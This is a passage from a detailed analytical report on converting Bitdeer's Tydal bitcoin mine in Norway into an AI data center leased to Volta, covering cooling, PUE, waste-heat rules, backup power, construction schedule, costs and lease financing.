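| Pipes to the computers | Many small branches, for rigs of several kilowatts each | New branches, for racks of about 200 kW each |
| Distribution units | Often simple, with few spare pumps | New or upgraded, with fine filters, spare pumps and leak detection |
| Main pipes and outdoor coolers | Already sized for the mine's heat | Possibly reusable, with spare units added |
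| Backup power for pumps | Usually none | Essential |
| Cooling for ordinary servers and storage | Little or none | New air-cooling equipment |

The mine's outdoor cooling equipment is the most valuable part to keep. The 175 MW expansion had to release about as much heat as the 180 MW campus will. Supermicro offers a cooling system for Vera Rubin with 1 MW towers, and Volta's halls would need more than 120 towers of that size, plus spares. Bitdeer has not announced how much of the mine's cooling equipment it is reusing.

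Most older buildings lack distribution units, dry coolers and a suitable water system, according to Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA's Rubin AI Factories*. Iceotope sells a cooling system that doesn't need them, so it has a reason to stress what these buildings lack, but the claim holds for air-cooled mines.

Spare pumps and backup power matter more in an AI hall because a chip without coolant overheats within seconds.

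### How much the cold helps

A dry cooler can't cool water below the temperature of the outside air, and in practice the water stays several degrees warmer. Suppose the gap is 6°C at the dry cooler and another 4°C at the heat exchanger. The system can then supply 45°C coolant with the dry cooler alone until the outside air reaches 35°C. Above that, the operator needs chillers, refrigeration machines that use far more electricity than fans.

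Vera Rubin racks at Tydal are expected to need no chiller in a normal year. The temperature there would have to come close to Norway's heat record before they did. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute puts that record at 35.6°C, set at Nesbyen in southern Norway in 1970. The business area planned next to the data center lies 422 to 465 meters above sea level, according to Tydal kommune. At that height in inland Trøndelag, July averages roughly 13°C and January several degrees below freezing.

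Bitdeer also has a large site at Rockdale, in central Texas, where summer afternoons often pass 35°C. Temperatures there exceed that level for an estimated 200 to 400 hours a year, or roughly 2% to 5% of the time. NVIDIA gives a lower figure for chiller use, "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates, or about 88 hours.

Running a chiller would cost little even at the higher estimate of 300 hours. A chiller that moves four units of heat for each unit of electricity would need about 30 MW to cool 121 MW of computers. Over 300 hours it would use 9 million kWh, less than 1% of what the computers use in a year. At 4 US cents per kWh, that would cost about $360,000. The actual cost would be lower because the dry coolers would still remove some of the heat.

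The cold is more useful for equipment that still needs cool air. Storage, network equipment and ordinary servers usually need air no warmer than about 27°C. If they made up a tenth of the IT load, and a Texas operator ran chillers for them 5,000 hours a year, the chillers would use about 15 million kWh a year. Tydal could do nearly all of that cooling with outside air. The climate would matter more if Volta installed GB300 racks, which Bitdeer says the site also supports, because racks from the generations before Vera Rubin cool some parts with air.

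In total, Tydal's climate saves at most about 24 million kWh a year compared with central Texas, or just under $1 million. The effect on capacity may be worth more. A Texas site has to reserve up to 30 MW to run chillers on its hottest afternoon, and if its grid connection is fixed, it can't promise that power to a tenant.

Severe cold also causes problems. Nvidia's coolant mixture starts to freeze at about -10°C, and winter nights in inland Trøndelag can be much colder. The outdoor loop therefore needs a stronger antifreeze mixture or a way to keep warm water circulating when the computers are off. Staff must keep snow and ice out of the dry coolers, though the site's workers have already run a bitcoin mine there through several winters.

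### What a PUE of 1.1 would save

At full load all year, 121 MW of computers use 1,060 million kWh, not counting overhead. Recent industry surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory organization, found an average PUE of about 1.55. The table compares that average with Tydal's target and with 1.2, an illustrative figure for an efficient new site. The assumed electricity price is again 4 cents per kWh.

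| PUE | Overhead per year | Cost of overhead | Computers that 133 MW can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 106 million kWh | $4.2 million | 121 MW |
| 1.2 | 212 million kWh | $8.5 million | 111 MW |
| 1.55 | 583 million kWh | $23 million | 86 MW |

Tydal's target would save 477 million kWh a year compared with the industry average, worth about $19 million. But that average includes many older and smaller data centers that an AI company wouldn't consider. Compared with a PUE of 1.2, which is a fairer baseline, the target would save $4.2 million a year. The savings would go to Volta, because it reimburses Bitdeer for electricity.

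Bitdeer gains from a lower PUE because more of the site's power is available for computers. At a PUE of 1.55, the same 133 MW would support 35 MW less IT capacity, which is worth about $85 million a year at Volta's average rent. At 1.2, Bitdeer would lose about 10 MW, or $24 million a year.

Cooling can take up to 40% of a data center's electricity, according to SINTEF's *GreenDC*. At a PUE of 1.1, all the overhead at Tydal, including cooling and the losses in transformers and battery systems, would be only 9% of the site's electricity. If those losses equal 5% of the IT load, about 6 MW is left for pumps, fans, lighting and everything else. A PUE of 1.1 is feasible with warm-water cooling in a cold place, but it isn't exceptional. Google has for years reported an average of about 1.1 across its large data centers, some of them in warm regions.

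### Testing the target

The PUE of 1.1 that Bitdeer advertises is a design target. To test it, the operator needs to meter the electricity entering the site and the electricity reaching the computers for 12 months, then divide the first total by the second. A reading from January alone would leave out the warmest weather.

The position of the inner meters can change the PUE. If they sit at the output of the battery system, any power lost between there and the racks counts as computing. Counting 2 MW of losses this way would lower Tydal's PUE from 1.10 to 1.08 without saving any electricity. The international standard for PUE, ISO/IEC 30134-2, therefore has separate categories for different meter positions, and a tenant should ask which category the operator uses.

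PUE is worse when the halls are half empty, because some overhead, such as transformer losses and lighting, hardly falls when there are fewer computers. If half of Tydal's 12 MW of overhead were fixed, the PUE would be about 1.15 with the computers at half load. Volta will need time to fill the halls, so the first year's result will probably miss the target even if the design works.

PUE also doesn't reflect one of the benefits of liquid cooling. The fans inside an air-cooled server count as part of the computer, so eliminating them, as Vera Rubin racks do, lowers the site's electricity use without improving its PUE.

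Because Volta pays for the electricity, Bitdeer has little financial reason to reduce energy overhead once the halls are running. A tenant in this position should ask for a lease that sets a maximum PUE, specifies the load and metering method for measuring it, and requires the landlord to pay for any excess.

### Heat for a neighboring business area

Tydal Data Center said in Gjerstad's survey that it expects a steady 140 MW of surplus heat at about 50°C after the rebuild. The bitcoin mine's heat was 25 to 40°C. The new temperature is consistent with Nvidia's design, in which coolant leaves the chips at 55°C and loses a few degrees in the heat exchanger.

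At full output in every hour, 140 MW comes to 1,226 million kWh a year, about a third of the surplus heat the survey identified in Trøndelag. A municipality of 770 people might have roughly 400 homes. Heating them would take about 6 million kWh, or 0.5% of the year's total, so Tydal needs new businesses to use the heat.

The municipality's March 2025 proposal set aside 112,320 square meters at Kirkvollstippen for businesses that could use the campus's waste heat. Pipes would carry the heat under the county road, and every building that needs heating would have to be ready to connect. The rules allow greenhouses, industry, warehouses and offices, as long as they are quiet. The first stage covers 28,300 square meters on an old rock dump from the 1950s hydropower works, and building there must be well advanced before the second stage can begin.

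No company has publicly agreed to take the heat. Tydal kommune started planning with a particular food producer in mind. After that company ruled out moving to Tydal, the municipality opened the area to business in general. In March 2026, Bitdeer was still describing plans to use the heat for food production on the neighboring property. In August, Bryhni spoke only of "opportunities for energy reuse".

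Water at 50°C can heat a greenhouse or a fish farm directly. District heating usually needs hotter water, so a supplier would have to add heat pumps. Norway has one working example, Hima Seafood's trout farm in Rjukan. The data-center company Green Mountain began supplying the farm with heat in autumn 2025, after several years of planning, according to Green Mountain's *Heat Reuse*. The farm uses the heat to warm its water and can send the cooled water back to the data center, according to Capacity's *Green Mountain heat reuse* (2026).

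Heating greenhouses with data-center heat is at an earlier stage. SINTEF's *Veg-IT-able* is a preliminary study of growing tomatoes with heat from a planned data center at Korgen, in northern Norway. Researchers have studied several heat projects since 2016, but few have led to construction, according to SINTEF's *Can data centres be built and operated responsibly?*.

Even a successful greenhouse would use very little of Tydal's heat. The plan allows buildings on up to 90% of the business area, or about 101,000 square meters. If greenhouses covered all of that and used an illustrative 400 kWh per square meter a year, they would need about 40 million kWh, or 3% of the heat supply. Demand would also be lowest in summer, so Bitdeer would still need enough dry coolers for the whole campus.

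The income would be small too. At 2 cents per kWh, the greenhouses would pay about $800,000 a year, compared with $232 million in rent from Volta. Gjerstad points out that the cost of pipes and heat exchangers can make a project unprofitable even when the heat is free. A user may also need a backup heat source. The mine had offered Statnett 80 MW of reserve, meaning it could cut its power use at short notice to steady the grid. If the AI halls did the same, they would supply less heat whenever they cut their power use.

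### What the law requires

Since 1 April 2025, anyone planning a new data center of more than 2 MW in Norway has had to analyze the costs and benefits of using its surplus heat. NVE must approve the analysis before construction starts. The rules don't cover upgrades of existing data centers, and NVE can't force a data center to use the heat even if the analysis shows a profit, according to the energy ministry's bill to amend the Energy Act, *Endringer i energiloven (utnyttelse av overskuddsvarme og krav til automatiske styringssystemer)* (2026). If the authorities treat Tydal's conversion as an upgrade, Bitdeer doesn't have to do the analysis.

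The cost-benefit analysis of surplus heat for a new building on an existing campus can be substantial. *Kost-nytteanalyse overskuddsvarme datasenter* (Bondal and Lindberg, 2026) is a 34-page analysis for Polar's site at Tørdal in southern Norway, where the company is adding a second building with 40 MW of IT capacity.

Parliament passed stricter rules on 26 May 2026. They extend the cost-benefit analysis to major upgrades of data centers and require the owner to use the waste heat if doing so would be profitable, unless NVE grants an exemption. The energy ministry's proposal for the detailed regulations, *Forslag til endringer i forskrift om kost-nytteanalyse*, would bring the rules into force on 1 July 2027. It would also lower the threshold to 1 MW of IT capacity and make owners consider possible heat users within at least 2 km.

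Volta's four halls are due to open before that date. The two later halls, planned for the second half of 2027, could fall under the new rules if Bitdeer starts work on them late enough. Under the proposal, an upgrade is major if it costs more than half as much as a comparable new data center. Bitdeer's remaining cost for Volta's halls is about $4 million per megawatt of IT capacity, a little under 40% of the $10.8 million per megawatt that a new data center might cost. The $4 million excludes what the company had already spent.

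The profitability test would probably spare Bitdeer from having to build a heat pipe in any case, because the pipe would earn nothing without a customer at Kirkvollstippen. NVE could still require Bitdeer to prepare for a later connection, for example by leaving room for heat exchangers and pipes, if it saw a good chance of the heat being used profitably.

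## Rebuilding the mining halls for Vera Rubin racks

Volta is renting four former mining halls, which were cheap to build. Tydal Data Center (2024), an application for an electrical license, puts the planned cost of six halls, their transformers and cables, and an administration building at 247 million kroner, then about $24 million. That was roughly $170,000 per megawatt for 140 MW of mining, excluding the rigs, Tensio's part of the grid connection and, apparently, the water cooling. Bitdeer's remaining cost for the AI rebuild is more than 20 times as much per megawatt. Reusing the halls therefore saves little money, but it saves time because the builders can start inside finished buildings that already have power.

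### What carries over from the mine

| Part | In the AI campus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Kept | Tydal Data Center AS owns the plot, and the zoning allows a data center |
| Substation and cables | Kept | The Nea substation is only about 200 meters away |
| Transformers | Kept, with additions | They supply 415 volts, which suits AI racks, but the AI halls need more power and spare units |
| Hall shells | Kept | The walls and roofs are nearly new |
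| Water loop | Partly kept | The main pipes and outdoor coolers may be large enough |
| Power distribution in the halls | Rebuilt | A rig can rely on one supply, while an AI rack needs at least two |
| Backup power | New | A mine can stop at any moment |
| Fiber | New | Mining rigs exchange very little data |
| Floors | Checked, perhaps strengthened | A full rack puts well over a tonne on less than one square meter |
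| Fire protection | Upgraded | Each hall will hold far more expensive equipment |
| Security | Upgraded | The computers will hold an AI company's models and its customers' data |

The application describes the substation more clearly than the directory entry that credits it to Bitdeer. Tensio builds and runs the transformers at Nea that lower the regional grid's 132 kV to 22 kV, and the data center pays for them. Eight sets of underground cable run from the transformers to two switchgear buildings on the campus. Each set can carry 30 MW, so six could supply all 180 MW.

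However, all eight sets start at Nea, so a fault that shut down the whole substation would cut off the campus unless Bitdeer has added another route since 2024. The "dual grid connectivity" that Bryhni advertises may refer to the separate lines that feed Nea or to the two groups of cables leaving it.

The mine's plan for the halls had 42 busbars (enclosed metal conductors that run along a room) with 210 connection points rated at 1,200 amps each. At 415 volts, one point can deliver about 860 kW, enough for three Vera Rubin racks at Nvidia's highest power setting. So the old wiring could carry the load, but the builders have to rearrange it so that every rack can draw power from separate sources.

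The six halls cover 10,360 square meters and had a planned cost of 51.5 million kroner, or about 5,000 kroner per square meter, which is the price of a plain industrial shed. Space shouldn't be a problem, since each of Volta's halls would hold about 100 racks in roughly 1,700 square meters. If the floors are concrete slabs on solid ground, they can probably carry the racks, but an engineer has to confirm it.

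A fire at Bitdeer's bitcoin-mining site in Massillon, Ohio, damaged two buildings with 26 MW of capacity. By August 2026 the company had recovered a significant part of the rebuilding cost through a supplier's insurance. A similar fire at Tydal could destroy roughly $1 billion worth of computers in a single hall. An AI hall therefore needs early smoke detection, walls that stop a fire from spreading and a way to put it out without soaking the racks. Large lithium batteries also need to be kept well away from the halls.

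The network needs the most new cable. Each GPU package needs at least one fast link to a switch outside its rack, so Volta's halls would need about 28,000 to 30,000 links, plus roughly as many again at each higher level of switches. Viseth reports that workers are also laying new fiber to the site. Two fiber routes in separate trenches would keep a single digging accident from cutting off the campus.

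### Four power systems that share the load

A summary of a Bitdeer earnings call describes the backup supply as "4N/3". N is the power that the computers and cooling need. The operator installs four systems, each able to supply a third of N, so the total capacity is four-thirds of N and any three systems can supply all of N.

For a campus of 180 MW, each of the four systems would need a capacity of 60 MW. In normal operation each carries 45 MW, or 75% of its capacity. If one fails, the other three rise to 60 MW each.

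The failed system's load has to spread evenly over the other three. Engineers can arrange this by connecting each rack to two of the four systems, A, B, C and D. Each of the six possible pairs supplies 30 MW of equipment, half from each system. If A fails, the racks it shares with B draw their missing 15 MW from B, and the same applies to C and D, so each remaining system takes on exactly 15 MW more.

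A more traditional design, called 2N, duplicates the whole supply and would need 360 MW of equipment at Tydal instead of 240 MW. The cheaper design works only if the operator never loads a system above 75%, and it can't handle two simultaneous failures. If A and B both failed, the racks connected to that pair would lose all their power, and C and D would have only 120 MW for the remaining 150 MW of load.

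The same limit explains why Bitdeer probably needs more transformers. The mine's expansion had 54 with a combined rating of 170 megavolt-amperes (MVA), or nine per hall if spread evenly. Nine can supply at most 28 MW, while each of Volta's halls needs about 33 MW. With transformers running at 75% load, the whole campus would need about 240 MVA of capacity. Even with the older mine's 20 transformers, it would have only 220 MVA.

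### Whether the batteries hold 60 MW or 60 MWh

The earnings-call summary describes the batteries as four systems of 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), protecting 180 MW. Megawatt-hours measure how much energy a battery stores, and megawatts measure how fast it can deliver that energy. A 4N/3 design requires three of the four systems to be able to carry the full load, and three 60 MW systems would carry exactly 180 MW. Each system therefore almost certainly has a power rating of 60 MW, and the summary may have written "MWh" instead of "MW" by mistake.

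It is also possible that each system delivers 60 MW and stores 60 MWh. The choice makes a large difference to the backup time:

| Storage in each system | Four systems at 180 MW | Three systems at 180 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 60 MWh | 80 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 MWh, a common size for short backup at this power | 6.7 minutes | 5 minutes |

The real times would be somewhat shorter, because operators rarely charge batteries completely or drain them to zero.

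The larger figure is more likely. Viseth describes the battery as the largest in the Nordic countries and able to carry the data center's full 180 MW. Batteries in Finland already store more than 100 MWh, so a 20 MWh battery would be the largest only by power. Bryhni also wants the campus to switch to batteries when the grid is under strain, which would help little if they lasted only a few minutes. The cost of the larger battery is also reasonable, since 240 MWh at an illustrative $200 per kWh would cost $48 million, about a tenth of the remaining budget.

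Batteries of that size would help with the weakest part of Tydal's grid agreement, which lets Tensio disconnect 80 MW of the 180 MW. Volta's halls need 133 MW, so the batteries would have to add 33 MW to the remaining 100 MW. At 240 MWh, they could do that for about seven hours. With all six halls full, they would have to supply 80 MW and would last three hours. After covering a cut that long, they would have no charge left for another fault soon afterward.

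Diesel generators would keep the campus running for days. Viseth mentions none, and neither does Bitdeer's announcement of the construction contract, so Tydal may rely on batteries alone. In a conventional data center, the batteries only bridge the short gap until the generators start. Without generators, a grid failure that outlasted the batteries would stop the computers. An AI company with several sites might accept this, because an hour is plenty of time to save the state of a training run and redirect users to other data centers, but a tenant whose only computers were in Tydal probably wouldn't.

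Viseth also reports a high-voltage capacitor bank to smooth the GPUs' uneven power draw. During training, thousands of GPUs calculate together and then wait for data together, so their power use can jump within a fraction of a second. A capacitor bank mainly keeps the voltage steady and stores very little energy, so the batteries would probably have to absorb the larger swings.

### The contractor and the schedule

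Data Center Installations AS (DCI) is Bitdeer's design and construction partner at Tydal. Under the contract announced in Bitdeer (2026), DCI is to develop the site and convert it to AI, following Nvidia's reference design, a standard published plan for buildings that house Nvidia's computers. DCI designs, installs, tests and maintains the technical systems of data centers. Its co-founder, Bjørn Arve Olsen, said the way the parties had organized the work gave "close control over both costs and progress". Neither company published the contract price or said who pays if the work is late.

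Bitdeer chose DCI for its work with several leading Norwegian operators but named no earlier DCI project of this size. DCI's parent group, Sparc, has just over 1,000 employees in Sweden and Norway. Viseth reports many hundreds of workers at Tydal, so presumably many of them come from other firms.

In January, Bitdeer was still planning and designing the conversion (Bitdeer, 2026). It signed the DCI contract in March without a tenant, and in its update for May it reported that the lease was in "advanced stages of negotiations". Starting early saved several months, but DCI began before Bitdeer knew exactly what its tenant would want. Following Nvidia's design reduced the risk of expensive changes.

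The schedule has already stretched. In March Bitdeer expected all 180 MW in December 2026. By August it had divided the work into three phases:

- two of Volta's halls, with 60.5 MW of IT capacity, on 31 December 2026;
- Volta's other two halls, with another 60.5 MW, on 31 March 2027;
- two more halls, with 47 MW of gross capacity, in the second half of 2027.

Only 66.5 MW of gross capacity, or 37% of the original total, is still due in December. Bitdeer hasn't described this as a delay, and Volta may have asked for these dates. Bryhni told Viseth that he had set aside a quarter of the capacity for his own projects, including computing time for Norwegian researchers. He probably meant the two later halls, since they make up 26% of the campus. Bitdeer lists those halls for colocation or its own AI cloud.

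### What the conversion costs

On its August earnings call, Bitdeer estimated the remaining capital expenditure at about $500 million and said this was much cheaper than a typical data center on undeveloped land. Spread over Volta's 121 MW of IT capacity, that is $4.1 million per megawatt, or 38% of the roughly $10.8 million per megawatt that developers commonly quote for a new building. Bitdeer did not make clear whether the $500 million also covers the two later halls. If it does, the figure falls to about $3 million per megawatt.

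The "remaining" figure excludes what Bitdeer spent before August on the purchase of the company, the mining halls and the first months of the conversion, including any deposits for equipment. Some of this can be estimated. Bitdeer spent $116 million worldwide from April to June on building data centers, buying GPUs and shipping rigs, so it spent at most that much on Tydal in those months. Adding the full $116 million, the $33 million purchase and the $24 million planned for the mine brings the total to $673 million, or $5.6 million per megawatt.

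That estimate includes the Molde landlord, which was part of the purchase, and other sites covered by the $116 million, but it omits the mine's water cooling and whatever Bitdeer paid in July. Even so, the conversion is almost certainly cheaper than a new building. For the costs to be equal, Bitdeer would have to have already spent about $800 million on Tydal, and all its property and equipment worldwide, including the rigs, stood at $1.1 billion at the end of 2025. Part of the saving may come from doing without diesel generators, which the price of a new data center normally includes.

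The computers cost several times as much as the building. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) estimates that Microsoft's planned data center near Narvik, in northern Norway, has a capital cost of $3.5 billion for 92 MW of IT capacity, or $38 million per megawatt. This evidently includes the chips, so comparing it with Bitdeer's $4.1 million per megawatt would make Tydal look misleadingly cheap. At Narvik's price per megawatt, Tydal's 121 MW would cost about $4.6 billion, including computers.

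Bryhni gave Viseth a far higher number, saying Volta had put its investment at about ten times the value of the lease, which would be 500 billion kroner. That figure can't be right. It is more than $50 billion, or over $400 million per megawatt, and five times what Volta's customer is reportedly paying. Bryhni may have multiplied the wrong amount, since ten times Bitdeer's remaining $500 million would be $5 billion, close to the estimate based on Narvik.

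### Progress by early December

The first handover date is less than four weeks away. On 20 November Bryhni compared the site to an anthill, and Viseth called the schedule very tight. Besides the halls and batteries, the company had built a road to the municipality's neighboring plot, with pipes for waste heat and ducts for power and fiber.

Before a handover, the contractor has to show that the equipment works together. Engineers usually fill a hall with load banks, which are large heaters that draw as much power as the future computers, and then switch off parts of the supply. This can take several weeks, and each fault means a repair and another test. To meet the date, DCI should be running these tests on the first two halls now. A slip into January or February would not be surprising for a nine-month job, and each month of delay would postpone nearly $10 million of rent.

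Bitdeer also needs most of the battery systems for the first phase. If they serve the whole campus, the first 66.5 MW would need two 60 MW systems, and a third would have to be working to keep the first halls running if one failed.

After the halls are handed over, Volta still has to install the racks, connect them to the cooling and network, and test them before the AI service can start. The first phase would hold about 200 racks if Volta divides its computers equally. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its partners would sell Vera Rubin systems from the second half of the year, and on 20 October Evertiq still called Vera Rubin an upcoming platform. Neither Dell nor Volta appears to have announced a delivery to Tydal.

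Volta also has to pay for the racks. Stanciuc reported that JPMorgan was still gauging lenders' interest in late August in a $5 billion package to fund Volta's expansion. If the new racks are late, Volta could ask for the older GB300, which the halls also support. A delay would hurt Volta before Bitdeer, because rent can begin once a hall is ready for service, even if it is empty.

### How a conversion falls behind

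In the autumn of 2025, Bitdeer was converting a small 13 MW bitcoin mine at Wenatchee, in Washington State, into an AI data center and aimed to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Fly's *Bitdeer mines 511 Bitcoins in October*. By August 2026 it had removed the mine and was receiving the main equipment, but it was still waiting for approval of its design and building permit. It also planned to change the design to fit Nvidia's latest GPUs, and it no longer gave a completion date.

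Each problem can make the others worse. A newer rack draws more power and gives off more heat, so engineers have to recalculate the cables, pipes and pumps. Equipment ordered for the old design may no longer fit, and the authorities may need to see new drawings. The site earns nothing in the meantime, but the loss at Wenatchee is minor because 13 MW of mining would bring in only about $6 million a year before electricity costs, at December's hashprice.

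Other Bitdeer projects have slipped for different reasons:

| Project | Earlier target | Later date | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoxville, AI conversion | Late 2026, for 10 MW | Third quarter of 2027 | Redesign for larger customers |
| Massillon, 21 MW of mining | November 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Late electrical components |
| Tydal, mining expansion | Late 2024 | Complete by October 2025 | The electrical license came only in March 2025, though other causes may have contributed |

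Tydal is safer than Wenatchee in one important respect, because Bitdeer has planned the rebuild for Vera Rubin since it hired DCI. The site also has its zoning and electrical license. Late parts could still delay the work, since a hall can't pass its tests without every major transformer, switchboard and pump. The site's mining expansion, a much simpler job, took nearly a year longer than planned in the 2024 application.

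### Signs that Tydal is finished

A ribbon-cutting or a statement that the halls have power would prove little, because the site has had power for years. Better evidence would include:

- **Acceptance by Volta.** The tenant confirms that it has taken over the halls and gives the date and the IT capacity. Bitdeer's own statement that a phase is complete would be weaker.
- **A full-load test.** An independent engineer reports that the halls ran at 60.5 MW of IT load and kept running when the testers switched off one of the four power systems.
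- **Equipment visible from above.** Epoch AI uses satellite images to follow the construction at Narvik, and anyone could do the same at Tydal. A standard battery container holds about 5 MWh, so 240 MWh would fill nearly 50 of them. Their number would also help settle whether the 60 MWh figure is right.
- **Rent in Bitdeer's accounts.** Two halls should bring in about $29 million in their first full quarter. Another miner, Cipher, reached this stage in the third quarter of 2026, when it recorded its first revenue from an AI lease, according to NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026). Cash received is the stricter test, because accounting rules can spread later rent increases over the whole lease and so make the first year's revenue higher than the payments.
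- **Computers at work.** Metered consumption rises to tens of megawatts and stays there, and Volta or its customer reports that the racks are in service.

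## Setting the lease and financing the work

Bitdeer's rent depends on two separate contracts, one between Volta and its customer, reportedly Anthropic, and another between Volta and Bitdeer. Dell will supply its PowerRack systems to Volta and help install them, according to *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026). Bitdeer pays the builders and the electricity bills.

The Energy Mag points out that the lab's contract and the lease have different parties and different lengths. The lab has no known contract with Bitdeer. If the lab stopped paying, Bitdeer could claim only from its tenant, Volta Tydal AS, and any guarantor of the rent. Neither company has said whether the tenant's parent, Volta Infra Holdings, guarantees the rent.

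### Whether all $10 billion is for Tydal

Reports differ on how much of the lab's contract Tydal will supply. The Decoder says the computing comes from Tydal, and WowTale reports that Volta's announcement described a $10 billion partnership with Bitdeer for a site in Norway. The Energy Mag expects only part of the service to come from Tydal and says the companies have not disclosed the share. Bitdeer told investors that Volta, its tenant, has more than 1,000 MW of projects in development, so Volta could use other sites too.

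Volta's borrowing is better evidence. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs completed the sale of a $5 billion loan package for Volta on 15 October, according to 财联社's *Anthropic也要付10%高息，AI债市怎么了？* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The six-year package totals $5.012 billion, of which $3.712 billion is for about 36,000 Nvidia GPUs and $1.3 billion is security for the lease, according to figures from the loan-data service PitchBook LCD cited in 李's *不予兜底！高盛、摩根大通拒绝承销11%高息AI芯片贷，AI融资风险谁来接？*.

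The GPU order closely matches the power capacity of Volta's four halls. It would fill exactly 500 Vera Rubin racks, and 121 MW would give each rack 242 kW. A rack at Nvidia's MaxQ setting draws about 190 kW, or 243 kW after adding 28% for supporting equipment, the overhead implied by Bitdeer's Malaysian plans. Volta therefore probably intends to run its GPUs below full power, which would let it install more than the 28,000 to 30,000 that the halls could power at the highest setting.

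If the whole contract is for Tydal, the lab will pay about $1.67 billion a year, or $13.8 million per megawatt of IT capacity. The table shows an estimate of where that money goes, assuming that Volta repays the GPU loan in equal installments over six years at 11% interest, roughly the reported yield, and that electricity costs 4 US cents per kWh.

| Item | Per year | Per megawatt of IT capacity |
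|---|---|---|
| Payments from the AI lab | $1,667 million | $13.8 million |
| Rent and service fees, average of the first six years | $250 million | $2.1 million |
| Electricity at full load | $47 million | $0.4 million |
| GPU loan, interest and repayment | $877 million | $7.3 million |
| Net interest on the $1.3 billion behind the lease | $85 million | $0.7 million |
| Left over | $408 million | $3.4 million |

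More than half of the lab's payments would go toward the chips. The remaining $408 million would have to cover staff, repairs, network lines, software and tax before Volta made a profit. That amount would be smaller if the lab's payments started low while the racks were still arriving.

The listed costs come to about 76% of the lab's payments. If Tydal supplied much less than three-quarters of the contract, its income would not cover those costs within six years. Lenders would then have had little reason to accept the deal unless Volta had other income to offer.

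IREN's contract with Microsoft provides a rougher check. Microsoft is paying about $9.7 million per megawatt a year for computing on an older generation of chips. At that price Tydal would earn $7.0 billion over six years.

Tydal therefore very likely supplies most of the $10 billion contract, and probably all of it, although no company has confirmed the share. With 36,000 GPUs running continuously, $10 billion comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour.

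### Rebuilding the $4.7 billion

Bitdeer has not published the starting rent, but $160 a month per kilowatt, or $232.3 million in the first full year, reproduces its totals.

If rent rises 3% a year, the total after n years is the first year's rent multiplied by (1.03ⁿ − 1) / 0.03. For 16 years the multiplier is 20.16, which gives $4.68 billion and an average of $202. For 24 years it is 34.43, which gives $8.00 billion. The published figures are consistent with one another and show that the 3% increases continue through the eight-year extension.

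The last column of the next table discounts the rent payments to their value at the start of the lease, assuming each year's rent arrives at year-end. The discount rate is 9.25% a year, the yield investors recently required on bonds for a Virginia data center leased to CoreWeave, according to 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价*.

| End of year | What happens | Rent paid by then | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
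| 6 | The lab's reported contract ends | $1.5 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10 | Volta may leave without a fee | $2.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 16 | The base term ends | $4.7 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 24 | The extension, if used, ends | $8.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

Only the first $2.7 billion is a minimum commitment. The other $2.0 billion, 43% of the announced total, depends on Volta choosing to stay after year 10. Bitdeer says in a note to its announcement that the totals assume "full performance" of the agreement, meaning that Volta makes every payment for the whole term.

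The right to leave favors Volta. By year 11 the rent will have risen to about $215 per kilowatt a month. If similar halls then rent for $150, Volta can move out or ask for a lower rent by threatening to leave. If they rent for $300, it can stay on the old terms until year 16 and then extend for eight more years. Bitdeer bears the risk that market rents fall after year 10, but it can't raise Volta's rent by more than 3% a year. It may have accepted these terms in return for a high starting rent or a quick signature.

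Bitdeer expects to keep 90% of the rent, but The Energy Mag notes that this measure leaves out corporate expenses, depreciation and financing costs, so it isn't a profit margin.

### Why Volta repays the electricity

The lease is a modified gross lease. Volta pays one combined amount for rent and services and reimburses Bitdeer separately for electricity. On Bitdeer's second-quarter call, Haris Basit said this protects the company's margin from changes in energy prices.

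Electricity at $47 million a year would equal a fifth of the first year's rent. If Bitdeer had included it in a fixed rent, a year of high electricity prices could have wiped out that year's income from the lease. At the 2022 average price in southwestern Norway, 210 euros per MWh, the same electricity would cost about 245 million euros, more than the first year's rent. Prices in central Norway were far lower that year, but nobody can guarantee that they will stay low until 2042.

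Volta is also better placed to bear this cost because it controls how hard the GPUs run. A landlord charging a fixed price would lose money whenever its tenant ran them at a higher power setting. Volta may in turn pass the cost on to the lab, but the terms of their contract are private.

Bitdeer still bears some risk if it pays the electricity bill first and collects from Volta afterward. If Volta fell three months behind, it would owe Bitdeer about $12 million for electricity on top of $58 million in rent. A landlord can reduce that risk by asking for payment in advance or by having the bank guarantee cover electricity as well as rent. Bitdeer has not said whether the Tydal guarantee covers electricity.

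### A six-year customer and a ten-year commitment

If the lab's six years begin when the halls open in early 2027, they will end in early 2033. Assuming the ten years run from each handover, Volta can't leave the first two halls without a fee until the end of 2036, or the other two until March 2037. Stanciuc said any lender would ask first about the gap between these dates.

Rent for years 7 to 10 comes to $1.16 billion, and electricity at 4 cents would add about $190 million. No known customer has committed to paying for those years.

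The easiest solution is for the lab to renew. It would already have its software running at Tydal, and the GPU loan would be paid off, so Volta could offer a much lower price. To cover rent and electricity after the renewal, Volta would need about $2.8 million per megawatt a year, or about $1.07 per GPU-hour, before staff and repairs. That is a fifth of what the lab reportedly pays now.

If the lab leaves, Volta could rent the same GPUs to other customers. The low break-even price makes this plausible if someone still wants six-year-old chips. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation roughly every year, and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Volta might have to replace the racks, which would take another loan of several billion dollars. The halls might also need new pipes and wiring for the hardware Nvidia sells in 2033.

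Volta could also try to pass the halls to another company. A landlord usually reserves the right to approve a new occupant, and the published terms don't show whether this lease allows a transfer.

Lenders have accepted similar gaps elsewhere. In August 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against customer contracts averaging about three, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The loan allows CoreWeave to renew those contracts or give the capacity to other customers, subject to conditions, according to *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (The Energy Mag, 2026). But investors charged more for it. 李 reports that the interest margin over the benchmark rate rose from an initial range of 4.25–4.5 percentage points to 5.5.

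At Tydal, Volta and Bitdeer instead bear the risk of the years after the lab's contract ends. Volta's loan runs for six years, about as long as the contract, so its lenders can expect repayment while the lab is still paying.

| Event | Who loses first | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
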